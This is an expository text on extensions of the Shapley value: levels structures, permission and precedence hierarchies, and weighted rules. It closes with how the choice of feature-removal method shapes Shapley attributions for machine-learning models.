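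For example, ((1,2),3),4 stands for a tree whose root divides into {1, 2, 3} and player 4. The branch {1, 2, 3} divides into {1, 2} and player 3, and {1, 2} divides into players 1 and 2.

### Sharing a dividend down the tree

The levels value passes every dividend down from the root. At each branching, it divides the incoming amount equally among the branches that contain members of the dividend's set.

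Suppose four players are worth 24 when all of them are present and nothing otherwise. The only dividend is the 24 of the full set, and its division depends on the tree:

| Tree | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ((1,2),3),4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| (1,2),(3,4) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At the root of the tree ((1,2),3),4, player 4 and the branch {1, 2, 3} get 12 each. Within that branch, player 3 and the pair {1, 2} get 6 each, and players 1 and 2 get 3 each. In the tree (1,2),(3,4), each pair gets 12 and each player gets 6.

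If the 24 were instead the dividend of {1, 2, 4}, player 3 would get none of it. In the first tree, player 4 would still get 12, but the other 12 would all go to {1, 2}, so players 1 and 2 would get 6 each.

For the general formula, take a player i and a set T that contains i. Follow the tree from the root to player i, and let b₁, b₂, …, b_k be the numbers of branches that contain members of T at the successive branchings. Player i's levels value is the sum of

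d(T)/(b₁ × b₂ × … × b_k)

over all sets T that contain i. With no groups there is one branching, b₁ is the size of T, and the formula gives the Shapley value. With one level of groups it gives the Owen value.

A player's levels value is also the average of its marginal contributions over all admissible orders of arrival, which are those where the members of every branch, at every level, arrive consecutively. Each of the two trees in the table has three branchings with two branches, which can arrive in either sequence, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 24 orders are admissible. In the game worth 24, the last player to arrive contributes all 24. In the tree ((1,2),3),4, player 4 is last in four of the eight orders, player 3 in two, and players 1 and 2 in one each, so their values are again 12, 6, 3 and 3.

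The two definitions agree because shuffling the branches separately at each branching produces a random admissible order. In the unanimity game on T, the member of T who arrives last contributes 1. For player i to arrive last, i's branch must come last among the b₁ branches at the root that contain members of T, which has probability 1/b₁. The same must happen at the next branching, with probability 1/b₂, and so on down to player i. Multiplying these probabilities gives the fraction in the formula, and linearity extends the result to all games.

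To see how dividends of different sets combine, suppose a retail chain, player 4, joins the three firms of the earlier example. The chain adds nothing to any smaller set, but raises the worth of all three firms together from 34 to 58. The dividends are therefore those of the three-firm game plus 24 for the full set of four. The manufacturer and distributor 2 still form one company, and the company and distributor 3 now form an alliance that deals with the chain, so the tree is ((1,2),3),4. The three firms receive their Owen values of 17, 9 and 8 from the old dividends, and the new dividend adds 3, 3, 6 and 12 for the four players in order. Their totals are 20, 12, 14 and 12. Without groups, they would receive 24, 16, 12 and 6.

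### Winter's axioms

Besner (2021), in *Harsanyi support levels solutions*, states Winter's theorem that the levels value is the only rule satisfying four axioms. Efficiency and the null-player axiom are the same as for the Shapley value. Additivity applies to games with the same tree, and symmetry between branches replaces ordinary symmetry.

The symmetry axiom uses the level game, which generalises the group game by merging each branch at a chosen level of the tree into a single player. If two sibling branches are interchangeable in the level game, the members of one must receive the same total as the members of the other. At the lowest level each branch is a single player, so this one axiom covers both of Owen's symmetry conditions.

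The axiom does not compare branches that split off at different nodes. All four players are interchangeable in the game worth 24, but player 4's only sibling in the tree ((1,2),3),4 is the whole branch {1, 2, 3}. Player 3 can therefore receive 6 while player 4 receives 12.

The uniqueness proof extends Owen's by induction from the root downwards. Take one part d(T)·u_T of a game.

1. By the null-player axiom, players outside T receive 0, and so do branches with no member in T.
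2. At the root, the branches that contain members of T are interchangeable in the level game, because nothing has any worth unless all of them are present. By efficiency and symmetry between branches, they share d(T) equally.
3. Suppose the axioms have already determined the total for some branch that contains members of T. When it divides, the smaller branches that contain members of T are interchangeable in the next level game for the same reason, so they share the total equally.
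4. Repeating step 3 determines every player's payoff in this part of the game, and additivity gives the payoffs in the whole game.

The levels value satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom because it averages marginal contributions. Symmetry between branches follows from consistency between levels, which means that the payoffs of a branch's members sum to the branch's own payoff in the level game, with the part of the tree above it unchanged. Consistency holds because the members of a branch arrive together in every admissible order, so their contributions sum to what the merged branch would contribute at that point. Averaging over the orders preserves this equality. In the level game, exchanging two sibling branches turns each admissible order into another, and pairing these orders proves symmetry as it did for the Shapley value.

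The manufacturer and distributor 2 together receive 20 + 12 = 32. Their company also receives 32 if it counts as one player in the tree ([12],3),4. If the company, 3 and 4 were ungrouped, its Shapley value would be 34, so a branch's total generally depends on the tree above it. Only the branches at the root receive their ordinary Shapley values in the level game.

Symmetry is the axiom that requires equal shares. Besner replaces it with a weaker condition, positivity, which requires that no player receive a negative amount in a game without negative dividends. Efficiency, additivity, the null-player axiom, positivity and consistency between levels then allow any rule that divides dividends at each branching in fixed nonnegative proportions. These proportions may depend on which siblings take part. Anyone who prefers equal division to the other rules must therefore justify treating sibling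 branches equally.

Additivity is easier to avoid. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya extend their theorem on the Owen value to trees, again replacing additivity and the null-player axiom with marginality.

### Balanced contributions

The 1996 theorem that derived the Owen value from conditions on how payoffs change when others leave the game also applies to trees. In *The principle of balanced contributions and hierarchies of cooperation*, Calvo, Lasaga and Winter prove that the levels value is the only efficient rule with balanced contributions. A rule has balanced contributions if, for any two sibling branches, each branch's total changes by the same amount when the other leaves the game.

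In the example with the retail chain, the condition determines the payoffs one branching at a time:

- Without the chain, the other three firms would receive 34, and without them the chain would receive 0. Their totals must exceed 34 and 0 by the same amount and sum to 58, so the three firms receive 46 and the chain receives 12.
- Without distributor 3, the company would receive 18, and without the company distributor 3 would receive 0. They share 46, so the company receives 32 and distributor 3 receives 14.
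- Without distributor 2, the manufacturer would receive 8, and without the manufacturer distributor 2 would receive 0. They share 32, so they receive 20 and 12.

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *Balanced per capita contributions and levels structure of cooperation*, prove uniqueness for a weighted version of the condition, and their argument also works here. Suppose two efficient rules satisfy the condition and agree in all games with fewer players. When a sibling branch leaves, both rules give the remaining branches the same totals. Balanced contributions therefore imply that the two rules' totals differ by the same amount for every sibling at a branching. At the root, these differences sum to 0 because both rules distribute v(N), so the two rules must give each branch the same total. The same reasoning applies at the next branching.

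The theorem does not assume additivity or consistency between levels, but it relies on payoffs in games that a branch has left. For an existing company, people may find those payoffs as hard to agree on as the payoffs in the full game.

A variant by Mikel Álvarez-Mozos and Oriol Tejada changes the tree instead of the set of players. If one of two players in the same lowest branch leaves all its groups and stands alone at the root, the other's payoff may change. The variant requires this change to be the same whichever player leaves. In the example, the manufacturer's payoff rises from 20 to 21 if distributor 2 stands alone, and distributor 2's rises from 12 to 13 if the manufacturer does. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues identify this condition and consistency between levels as the main properties in that characterisation.

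### Recursion down the tree is not recursivity

*Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms, relevant coalition functions* (Besner, 2020) explains how to compute the levels value from the top down. The first step divides v(N) among the branches at the root according to their Shapley values. An inner game like the one for the Owen value then divides each branch's total among its smaller branches, and so on down the tree. For the company, the inner game has solo worths of 8 and 0 and a joint worth of 32. The surplus is 24, and adding half of it to each solo worth gives 20 and 12.

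The recursivity axiom, by contrast, is a condition on interaction indices. Like a recursive procedure for dividing payoffs, it reduces a problem to smaller ones, but using such a procedure does not make a rule satisfy the axiom or show that the rule is the levels value.

With one level of groups, the surplus of a pair equalled its Shapley interaction. Here the company's surplus is 24, but the Shapley interaction of its members, the manufacturer and distributor 2, is 12 + 12/2 + 24/3 = 26. The Shapley interaction index divides the last dividend equally among the company, distributor 3 and the chain, so the company gets 8 of it, while the tree gives the company only 6. The first form of recursivity yields 24 if one replaces its Shapley values with levels values, using the tree above the company.

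Other rules can also share payoffs down the same tree. Besner examines one that extends Kamijo's rule to trees and gives the four firms 19, 13, 14 and 12. The company again has 32 to divide, but its members share the gain from outsiders equally.

### Large and small branches

Under the levels value, a branch with one player receives as much of a joint dividend as a sibling branch with a thousand. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga note that this may be unreasonable when the branches represent groups of different sizes. They instead require balanced contributions per head, which means that the members of one branch must lose as much on average when a second branch leaves as the second branch's members would lose if the first left. The only efficient rule that satisfies this condition divides the total at each branching using weights equal to the branches' sizes.

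In the game worth 24 with the tree ((1,2),3),4, the root now divides the total in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives 18 to {1, 2, 3} and 6 to player 4. The pair {1, 2} then gets 12 and player 3 gets 6, so every player gets 6, as under the Shapley value.

Besner allows arbitrary weights in the same procedure, since political influence or financial strength may matter more than size. The weights come from outside the worth function, so users have to justify them separately.

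When only some members of a branch help produce a dividend, they could carry the weight of the whole branch or just their own. Besner (2018), in *Two classes of weighted values for coalition structures*, illustrates this choice with the euro area, part of the European Union. In dealings with countries outside the Union, the euro countries would have the Union's full weight under the first rule and only their own weight under the second.

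Besner compares several rules in an example with nine players and the tree ((1,2),(3,4)), ((5,6),7), (8,9). The dividends are 1 for {3}, 2 for {1, 2}, 6 for {1, 2, 3}, 6 for {5, 6, 7}, 2 for {1, 2, 5, 7}, 5 for {1, 2, 3, 8, 9}, 6 for {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} and 12 for everyone except player 4. Player 4 adds nothing to any set. With weights equal to size, the total of 40 is divided as follows:

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
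|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels value (equal weights) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 7.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 7 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Balanced per head | 5.15 | 5.15 | 7.17 | 1.34 | 4.98 | 4.65 | 4.82 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Weight of the whole branch | 5.24 | 5.24 | 8.33 | 0 | 5.10 | 4.53 | 4.82 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Weight of participating members | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Under the levels value, player 7 receives 7, as much as players 5 and 6 together. Weighting by size reduces this advantage of standing alone, but each weighted rule lacks a property that the levels value has.

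The per-head rule gives player 4 a payoff for adding to the size of its branch. A rule that uses the weight of the whole branch gives player 4 nothing, but player 3's payoff would still fall from 8.33 to 5.5 if player 4 left. Besner defends this as mutual support, comparable to insurance: a player who contributes nothing in one game adds its weight to that of its partners, who may do the same for it in another.

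Using only the weight of the participating members avoids both effects but loses consistency between levels. With weights equal to size, it also removes the influence of the tree. At each branching, a player's share of d(T) is multiplied by the number of members of T in the player's smaller branch and divided by the number in the larger branch that contains it. The intermediate numbers cancel, leaving d(T)/t, which is the player's share under the Shapley value, so the last row of the table contains the ordinary Shapley values.

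A rule that weights branches by size cannot keep all these properties, as the earlier example of a null player who joins player 2's group shows. If all three players were essential, this rule would give the group 2/3. When player 3 is a null player, the level game is the same, so a consistent rule still gives the group 2/3. But without player 3, players 1 and 2 would receive 1/2 each.

The levels value avoids the conflict by ignoring the size of branches. Besner characterises it by efficiency, additivity, a weak form of symmetry and the condition that removing a null player changes nobody else's payoff. The weak form of symmetry requires equal totals for two sibling branches only when no member of either can contribute without all the other members of both. Anyone who thinks that a large branch deserves more therefore has to give up at least one of these properties.

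### How many contributions a player needs

Only certain sets can precede a player in an admissible order. At a branching with b branches, any selection of the b − 1 branches that don't contain the player may have arrived already, which gives 2ᵇ⁻¹ possibilities. The number of marginal contributions needed is the product of these numbers along the path from the root to the player, as a formula derived by Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues shows.

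In a balanced binary tree of 16 players, each player has one sibling branch at each of the four levels above it. The player's levels value is therefore the unweighted average of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 marginal contributions. The Shapley value without groups uses 2¹⁵ = 32,768 marginal contributions per player. Since the same sets serve several players, computing all 16 levels values requires the worths of only 171 nonempty sets, compared with 65,535 for the Shapley value.

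Computing the ordinary Shapley value exactly takes exponential time in general. Besner proves this by observing that changing the worth of any one set changes its members' payoffs, so an algorithm has to read all the worths. With 50 players, 2⁵⁰ elementary steps would take a 3.4 GHz processor about 92 hours, and a processor a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more players in the same time. For the levels value, the time needed to compute all n players' payoffs grows no faster than nᵈ log n if every branch divides into between two and d smaller ones at each level.

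How much a tree reduces the number of marginal contributions depends on its shape. If all 16 players branch off directly from the root, there is no reduction. There is also none for the deepest players in a tree that splits off one player at a time. In ((1,2),3),4, computing player 1's value takes eight marginal contributions, as many as without a tree, while computing player 4's takes only two. Player 1's eight contributions have equal weight, so its levels value equals its Banzhaf value.

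Like the Owen value, the levels value takes less computation than the Shapley value because it is a different quantity. In the game worth 24, player 1's levels value under the tree ((1,2),3),4 is half its Shapley value.

Machine-learning researchers took up the levels value late. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) suggested that games with nested groups could be useful for valuing data and features, but found that the field had not studied them. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) then applied the levels value to graph data, which consist of items and the links between them.

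### The tree as an assumption

Winter's theorem takes the tree as given, and none of the axioms gives a reason to choose one tree over another. In the game worth 24, the worth function treats all four players alike. Twelve trees have the same shape as ((1,2),3),4, since any of the four players can be attached at the root and any of the other three at the next level. The levels value satisfies every axiom in all twelve, but it gives each player 12 in three of them, 6 in three and 3 in six.

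A voting game shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose five people have one vote each and decide by majority. Without groups, each has a Shapley value of 1/5. If voters 1, 2 and 3 form one party and voters 4 and 5 another, the first party has a majority, so its members receive 1/3 each and voters 4 and 5 receive 0. If voters 1 and 2 also form a faction within their party, they receive 1/4 each and voter 3 receives 1/2. Any two of the faction, voter 3 and the smaller party have a majority, so voter 3 receives as much as the whole faction.

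Some groupings do not form a tree. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues mention a study by Sébastien Courtin that groups the parties in the European Parliament by both economic and political criteria. Parties grouped together under one criterion may be separated under the other, so the groups overlap. Turning them into a levels structure would require putting one criterion above the other, and reversing that order could change the payoffs.

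Evidence for a tree has to come from outside the worth function. Parliamentary groups have members, rules and a record of voting together, which an analyst can check before calculating anything. A tree that an algorithm builds from the regions of an image or the words of a sentence has to be justified differently, because another algorithm may produce a different tree for the same model and input.

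## Hierarchies of authority and order

In a levels structure, players belong to groups and groups belong to larger groups, but no player has authority over another. In a second kind of hierarchy, some players rank above others. A worker may need a manager's approval before acting, or one step in a process may have to come before the next. Arrows from superiors to subordinates represent such a hierarchy. In this section the arrows never form a cycle, but they need not form a tree, because a player may have several direct superiors.

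### Permission to act

*Games with Permission Structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991) studies organisations in which a player can act only with the consent of every superior, direct or indirect. The restricted worth r(S) of a set S is therefore the worth, in the original game, of the members of S whose superiors all belong to S. The permission value is the Shapley value of the restricted game r.

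Suppose a worker alone would produce 10 and a boss adds nothing. The ordinary Shapley value gives the boss 0 and the worker 10. If the worker needs the boss's permission, each alone is worth 0 in the restricted game, and the two together are worth 10. Whoever arrives second adds 10, so each receives 5.

For larger games, the permission value is quickest to calculate from dividends. The unanimity game on T becomes the unanimity game on T and all its members' superiors, because the members of T cannot act without their superiors' consent. By linearity, the permission value divides each dividend d(T) equally among the members of T and all their superiors. A worker with three superiors therefore keeps a quarter of what the worker could produce alone.

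Gilles and his co-authors begin with the sale of an object that its seller values at 10 dollars and two buyers value at 20 and 30. The Shapley value gives the seller 21⅔ dollars, the first buyer 1⅔ and the second buyer 6⅔. If the first buyer instead owns the object and the seller has only the right to use it, the seller needs the first buyer's permission. With the same valuations, the first buyer's share then rises eightfold to 13⅓, the seller also receives 13⅓, and the second buyer receives 3⅓.

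A superior's veto does not change the division if the subordinates could achieve nothing without the superior anyway. In the example of the three firms, the distributors are worth 0 without the manufacturer, so requiring the manufacturer's permission leaves the division at 18, 10 and 6.

Gilles and Owen also examined a version in which the consent of one direct superior is enough. The two versions are the same when nobody has more than one direct superior.

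### Paying a boss who produces nothing

The boss in the first example is a null player in the original game but receives 5. This violates the null-player axiom for the original worth function, which describes what people can produce. The axiom still holds in the restricted game, because the boss there adds 10 by joining the worker.

The equal split is wrong as an account of who produced the 10, because the worker could have produced all of it and the boss could only have prevented it. It is much more plausible as a prediction of how the two might divide the 10, since neither can get anything without the other.

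Gilles and his co-authors intend the permission value to reflect such power. In one of their examples, player 1 is above players 2, 3 and 4; player 2 is also above player 4; player 3 is above player 5; and player 4 is above player 6. If each of the six produces 1, player 1 receives 35/12 (about 2.92) and player 6 receives 1/4.

In another example with the same hierarchy, only players 5 and 6 are productive. They are worth 1 each alone and 5 together, so the ordinary Shapley value gives them 2.5 each. Under the permission value they receive 0.83 and 0.75, and the four managers above them share the other 3.42. Adding another manager with a veto would reduce the workers' shares further, even if that manager's consent served no purpose. This makes the permission value a poor basis for bonuses meant to reward production.

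Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, identify the assumptions behind these payments. The permission value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity and three further axioms:

- *Inessential player independence.* Suppose a player and all its subordinates are null players. Removing such players leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged.
- *Predecessor necessity.* Payoffs stay the same if the worth function changes so that a subordinate contributes nothing without a given direct superior.
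- *Equal strength.* In the unanimity game on all players, everyone receives the same amount.

For the unanimity game on a set T, predecessor necessity adds the superiors of T's members to T one by one. Inessential player independence removes all other players, and equal strength divides the worth equally among the remaining players. Linearity extends the result to all games.

Predecessor necessity is the axiom to reject if one thinks the boss should receive nothing. It treats a worker who needs the boss's permission to act the same as one who cannot produce anything without the boss.

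### Restricting the order of arrival

*The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) restricts the orders in which players can arrive. A precedence constraint requires one player to arrive before another. The worth function then needs to be defined only for feasible sets, which contain, for each member, every player who must arrive before that member. A player's precedence Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all orders that satisfy the constraints, with each order weighted equally.

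If the manufacturer must arrive before both distributors, only the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 remain. The manufacturer adds 6 in both. Distributor 2 adds 12 in the first order and 24 in the second, while distributor 3 adds 16 in the first and 4 in the second. Averaging over the two orders gives values of 6, 18 and 10.

The permission value gave the manufacturer 18 for the same kind of dependence. It makes a superior a partner in everything its subordinates do, whereas the precedence Shapley value credits each gain to the player who completes it. Faigle and Kern describe the two models as formally similar but based on complementary interpretations of the constraints, which lead to fundamentally different rules.

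The terminology can hide this difference. *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints* (Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz, 2015) points out that a feasible set in a permission structure includes its members' superiors, but under precedence constraints it includes their subordinates. With the same arrows, precedence constraints therefore make subordinates arrive before their superiors.

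Algaba and her co-authors give the example of a factory where workers make a product and managers sell it. The product brings in nothing until someone sells it, so the workers add 0 and the managers receive everything. This measures how much the last step adds once the earlier steps are complete. It would be hard to defend as a way to divide the revenue, since the managers would have nothing to sell without the workers.

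### Hierarchical strength

The symmetry axiom fails under such constraints on the order of arrival. If one of two equally necessary players always arrives first, the other always completes the pair and receives the whole dividend. Faigle and Kern replace symmetry with an axiom based on hierarchical strength. A player's strength in a feasible set S is the fraction of admissible orders in which that player is the last member of S to arrive. In the unanimity game on S, the axiom requires the members of S to receive payoffs in proportion to their strengths.

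Without constraints, each of the s members has strength 1/s, so the axiom requires an equal split. With constraints, the axiom, efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom together determine the precedence Shapley value. A player is null here if it adds 0 in every admissible order. The proof is the same as for the Shapley value, except that it uses only feasible sets and divides each dividend in proportion to strength instead of equally.

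The new axiom is less persuasive than symmetry as an independent argument for the rule, because applying it requires counting admissible orders, and a critic might question giving those orders equal weight. Algaba and her co-authors note that Faigle and Kern gave no reason to prefer hierarchical strength to other measures of a player's position.

When a hierarchy restricts the order in which players arrive, players who contribute nothing can affect the other players' shares. Suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 1 together and nothing apart, while player 3 adds nothing and has to arrive after player 1. The admissible orders are 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 2, 1, 3. Player 2 completes the pair in two of the three, so player 1 receives 1/3 and player 2 receives 2/3. Without player 3, they would receive 1/2 each. If a longer chain of such players has to follow player 1, making m players in all, player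 1's share falls to 1/m.

Their alternative, the hierarchical solution, calculates each player's strength in S using only the constraints among the members of S. Players 1 and 2 then receive 1/2 each whether or not player 3 takes part. The hierarchical solution satisfies the strength axiom only for the unanimity game on all players. In return, removing players who add nothing, and whose superiors all add nothing, does not change the other players' payoffs. Replacing hierarchical strength with another measure of a player's position gives a different rule.

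Algaba and van den Brink compare the rules in a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains players 1, 2 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Player 3 is above players 1 and 2, and player 4 is also above player 2. The precedence Shapley value gives players 1 to 4 payoffs of 1/5, 0, 0 and 4/5. The hierarchical solution gives them 1/3, 0, 0 and 2/3, and the permission value gives each of them 1/4.

### Weights on the orders

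Precedence constraints exclude some orders of the players and give the rest equal weight. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige introduced in 2020 to explain predictive models, allow any nonnegative weights on the orders that sum to one.

Suppose a person's education alone raises a predicted income by 4, occupation alone raises it by 6, and the two together raise it by 8. Weighting the two orders equally gives education (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and occupation (6 + 4)/2 = 5. An analyst who thinks that education influences occupation might use only the order with education first, which gives each feature 4.

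Both calculations satisfy efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and Weber's condition against negative payoffs. Weber proved that a method satisfies these four conditions exactly when it is a weighted average over orders of arrival. The conditions do not determine the weights, so the analyst needs separate evidence that education comes first.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, combine precedence constraints with a positive weight for each player. Players with larger weights tend to arrive later, as far as the constraints allow. Fill the places in an order from last to first. The candidates for each place are the remaining players whom no other remaining player has to follow. The probability of an admissible order is proportional to the product, over all places, of

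(weight of the player in that place) / (average weight of the candidates for that place).

If all weights are equal, every factor is 1 and the result is the precedence Shapley value. *A precedence constraint value revisited* (2016) finds that this value coincides with a particular weighted Shapley value when the hierarchy consists of layers.

The rule can be applied to a data market with three datasets. Datasets 1 and 2 contain the same information, so having either or both is worth 1. Dataset 3 is a copy of dataset 1 and must arrive after it, so it adds nothing. The possible orders are 2, 1, 3; 1, 2, 3; and 1, 3, 2. Dataset 2 precedes dataset 1 only in the first, so with equal weights datasets 1, 2 and 3 receive 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If dataset 2 has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, the orders have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and dataset 2's share drops to 0.1.

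The ordinary Shapley value would give 1/3 to each dataset. The constraint transfers the copy's credit to its source, as intended, but dataset 2 still receives 1/3 rather than the 1/2 it would receive without the copy. With ten copies of dataset 1, dataset 2 would receive only 1/12 under either rule, so an owner could still gain by registering copies of its own data. The hierarchical solution gives datasets 1 and 2 half each, however many copies there are.

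Lee and his co-authors derive their rule in two stages. The first uses efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom, the condition against negative payoffs and an axiom called maximal support. Under maximal support, a member of a feasible set who must come before another member receives nothing in the unanimity game on that set. These five axioms imply that the rule is an average over admissible orders, but they do not determine the probabilities of those orders.

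The second stage assumes that an order's probability is a product with one factor per place, and that only part of each factor depends on the players' weights. Within this family, the rule is the only one that favours candidates in proportion to their weights and gives all admissible orders the same probability when the weights are equal. These conditions concern the probabilities of orders, so they are harder to judge as principles of fair division than conditions on payoffs.

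All four rules below satisfy efficiency and linearity. They differ in the other two Shapley axioms:

| Rule | Null-player axiom | In place of symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Permission value | Fails in the original game | Equal shares for producers and their superiors |
| Precedence Shapley value | Holds | Hierarchical strength |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | Holds | Chosen weights on orders |
| Priority-aware Shapley value | Holds | Constraints and players' weights |

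In one experiment, Lee and his co-authors valued images from eight providers by their effect on a classifier's accuracy. One provider owned the originals. Another altered them, for example by rotating or blurring them, four used generative models to make new images, one copied images, and one copied them with false labels. With handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit, whereas precedence constraints gave it a negative value. Larger weights for the two copying providers reduced their values further. The researchers already knew who had copied from whom, so the experiment tests how the rule values known copies, not whether it can detect copying.

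Analysts often have to guess the constraints. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, replacing a coarse set of constraints with a more detailed one noticeably changed the attributions. When Lee and his co-authors altered the detailed constraints one at a time, most changes shifted the attributions by less than 5 percent of their overall size, but a few had visibly larger effects. They suggest using this test to find the constraints that most need checking.

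### Interaction when some sets cannot form

Precedence constraints also complicate recursivity, which computes the interaction between two players by comparing one player's value when the other is always present with its value when the other is always absent. The result can then depend on which of the two players one starts from, which it doesn't when all sets can form.

Suppose the manufacturer has to arrive before distributor 2, while distributor 3 can arrive at any time. The manufacturer's value is 10 when distributor 3 is always present and 6 when distributor 3 is absent, so the interaction between them is 4. Distributor 3's value is 10 (the average of 4 and 16) when the manufacturer is always present and 0 when the manufacturer is absent, so the same interaction would have to be 10, and no index can satisfy both equations.

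Christophe Labreuche studied interaction under such restrictions in *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions*. He found that recursivity no longer determines the interaction index uniquely from the Shapley value when some coalitions are forbidden, and proposed a weak recursivity axiom instead. Together with linearity and the dummy axiom, this axiom determines the index for pairs. A second theorem uses linearity, the dummy axiom and a partnership axiom. Both theorems take a Shapley value for the restricted game as given, so they do not help choose between the rules for single players.

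### Turning authority into nested groups

A tree of authority can also be converted into a tree of groups. *From Hierarchies to Levels* (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues, 2015) first separates the top player from everyone else, then divides the others into teams, each consisting of one direct subordinate of the top player and everyone below that subordinate. It splits each team in the same way, first separating its head from the rest. The levels value of the resulting tree gives the payoffs.

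Suppose player 4 is above player 3, who is above players 1 and 2. The conversion produces the tree ((1,2),3),4. In the earlier game that is worth 24 when all four players are present and nothing otherwise, the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission value | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Levels value after conversion | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
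| Precedence, subordinates first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Precedence, superiors first | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Álvarez-Mozos and his co-authors characterise the converted rule by seven axioms, including efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom. The fourth requires that merging a team into its head leave the payoffs of everyone outside the team unchanged, and the fifth compares siblings at the bottom of the hierarchy. The last two apply to games in which adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. If every coalition without a given superior is worth nothing, that superior must receive at least as much as all its subordinates together. If every coalition without a given subordinate is worth nothing, the superior may receive no more than the subordinates' total. When both conditions hold, the superior therefore receives exactly as much as all its subordinates together, however many there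 are.

This rule satisfies the null-player axiom, so the boss who only gives permission receives 0 and the worker keeps the 10. The conversion affects how players share joint gains but does not give superiors a veto. It can also lose information about who is in charge. If a boss has a single subordinate at the bottom of the hierarchy, swapping the two gives the same pair. The conversion preserves all the information only if every player at the bottom has a sibling.

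*The Permission-Owen Value* combines the permission value with the Owen value for organisations in which one group needs another's permission. It applies this combined value to liability when groups of people cause harm through a series of wrongful acts.

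## Choosing the game: what it means to remove a part

The uniqueness theorem applies to a worth function that someone has already specified. To use it for a model, people rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The model's behaviour is a game whose players are parts of the model, such as its input features.
2. The four axioms are the right conditions for crediting the players of that game.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms.

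The conclusion is that a part's Shapley value is its contribution to the model's behaviour. Only the third premise is a theorem. Whether the other two are true depends on how well the game represents the model and on what the user wants to learn.

### Three ways to leave a feature out

The manufacturer and one distributor can do business without the other distributor, so anyone can observe what the two earn. But a trained model that computes its output from ten measurements has no output when given only seven. The analyst has to decide what v(S) means when some features are missing.

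Three methods are common. All of them keep the features in S at their values in the input to be explained, but they fill in the other features differently:

- Baseline removal uses fixed reference values, such as averages or black pixels.
- Marginal removal draws values from the features' overall distribution, regardless of the values in S, and averages the model's outputs.
- Conditional removal draws values only from cases that match the known values in S, and averages the outputs.

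Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always show the same temperature, 15 degrees on average. A model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ outputs the first reading and ignores the second. Today both thermometers show 25, so there are 10 degrees above the average to attribute. With 15 as the baseline for both, the results are:

| Removal | Neither known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
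|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Marginal | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Under conditional removal, the first reading can be inferred from the second. Whichever feature is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets half the credit.

The null-player axiom still holds, because the second thermometer adds 10 to the empty set and so is not a null player in the conditional game, even though the model never uses it. The two thermometers also have an interaction of 25 − 25 − 25 + 15 = −10 in this game, although the model contains no interaction.

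*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* therefore states a separate axiom, functional null, which gives 0 to any feature that the model ignores. Conditional removal violates it even when the correlation is imperfect. Let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation σ, and keep the model f = x₁. At the input (0, 1) the output equals its average, so the credits must sum to 0. The unused feature nevertheless gets σ/2, and the feature that the model uses gets −σ/2. (The paper prints −σ/2 for the unused feature, but that is the other feature's value.)

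Whether an unused feature should get credit depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a loan model uses a forbidden feature needs that feature's credit to be 0 if the model does not use it. But someone who can read only the second thermometer has good reason to give it credit if they want to know how much its reading helps predict the output.

Baseline and marginal removal have a different drawback. They run the model on combinations that never occur, such as 25 degrees on one thermometer and 15 on the other. Suppose training had instead produced a model that outputs x₂, or one that outputs the average of the two readings. All three models give the same output for every real pair of readings, and conditional removal credits each thermometer with 5 in all three. Baseline removal gives credits of 10 and 0 for the original model, 0 and 10 for the x₂ model, and 5 and 5 for the average.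 These baseline credits describe each formula correctly, but training may have produced one formula rather than another by accident.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are comparably good models that rely on different features. In the example, a faithful ranking puts thermometer 1 first for one model and thermometer 2 first for another, so it is not stable. Declaring a tie makes the ranking stable but incomplete, because the pair is left unranked.

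### Many Shapley values from one theorem

The uniqueness theorem does not help to choose among these methods, since each computes the Shapley value of a different game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists several such methods, some of which retrain the model without the missing features. It concludes that the differences between their results make the uniqueness theorem meaningless for explaining models. That goes a little too far, because the theorem still determines how to divide the worth once someone has chosen the game.

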